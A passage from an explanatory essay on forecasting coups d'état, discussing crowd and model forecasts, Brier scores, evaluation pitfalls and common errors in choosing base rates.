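Public forecasters have also found the question difficult. In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will there be a successful coup d’état in Africa*, the crowd's final forecast for one six-month period was 28 per cent, and the army then took power in Madagascar in October 2025. For an earlier period, a participant called efosong calculated base rates from two coup lists and several starting dates. The results ranged from 29 per cent, using Powell and Thyne's list for the 2010s, to 85 per cent, using the same list for the 2020s. The participant settled on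 48 per cent, and no coup succeeded in that period.

The Brier score, a standard way to grade such forecasts, squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50 per cent always scores 0.25. CoupCast scored 0.48 for 2018 and 0.20 for 2019, and the RAND crowd scored 0.52 for the period with the Madagascar coup. Three scores are too few to judge either project, but they show why forecasters should publish every forecast, including the failures.

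*Political Fragility* (Cebotari, Chueca-Montuenga and colleagues, 2024), a paper by economists at the International Monetary Fund, reports better results. It reports that their model gave a high probability to most coups from 2020 to 2023, which were not in the data it learned from. That matters only if the model also gave low probabilities where no coup occurred, because a model that rated every fragile state as high-risk would also have predicted most of those coups.

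High scores can also come from an easier task. *A Global Early-Warning System for Political Instability Using Machine Learning* reports an AUC of 0.95, but its "instability events" occurred in 11 per cent of country-years, about nine times as often as coup attempts in Ward and Beger's test.

None of these results shows that a model can estimate the risk in a rich democracy, because almost all the events happened elsewhere. Beger and his colleagues also left the United States out of the monthly forecasts they made in 2015.

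### Common errors

Four mistakes can spoil a forecast even when the data and arithmetic are sound.

- Using a rate for a different event. Powell and Thyne list 16 successful coups between March 2001 and December 2013, but only 15 count as irregular leadership changes. The exception is Togo in 2005, where the president died and the army installed his son. A question about military takeovers should include that case, and one about the forcible removal of leaders should not.
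- Counting a trend twice. A forecaster who starts with coups since 1960 may need to lower the rate because coups have become rarer. Someone who starts with the years since 2001 has already included most of that decline. Likewise, a rate for rich democracies needs no further reduction for wealth.
- Mixing attempts with successes. Ward and Beger's 10 per cent for Turkey in 2017 consisted of a 4 per cent chance of a successful coup and a 6 per cent chance of a failed one. Only the 4 per cent answers a question about who will hold power.
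- Reporting more precision than the inputs allow. Converting Davidson's guess gives 3.45 per cent over ten years, but the decimals come from the formula. "Perhaps 3 per cent, and quite possibly anywhere from 1 to 10" is a more honest forecast, and it should come with the reference class and the adjustment for AI so that others can change either one.
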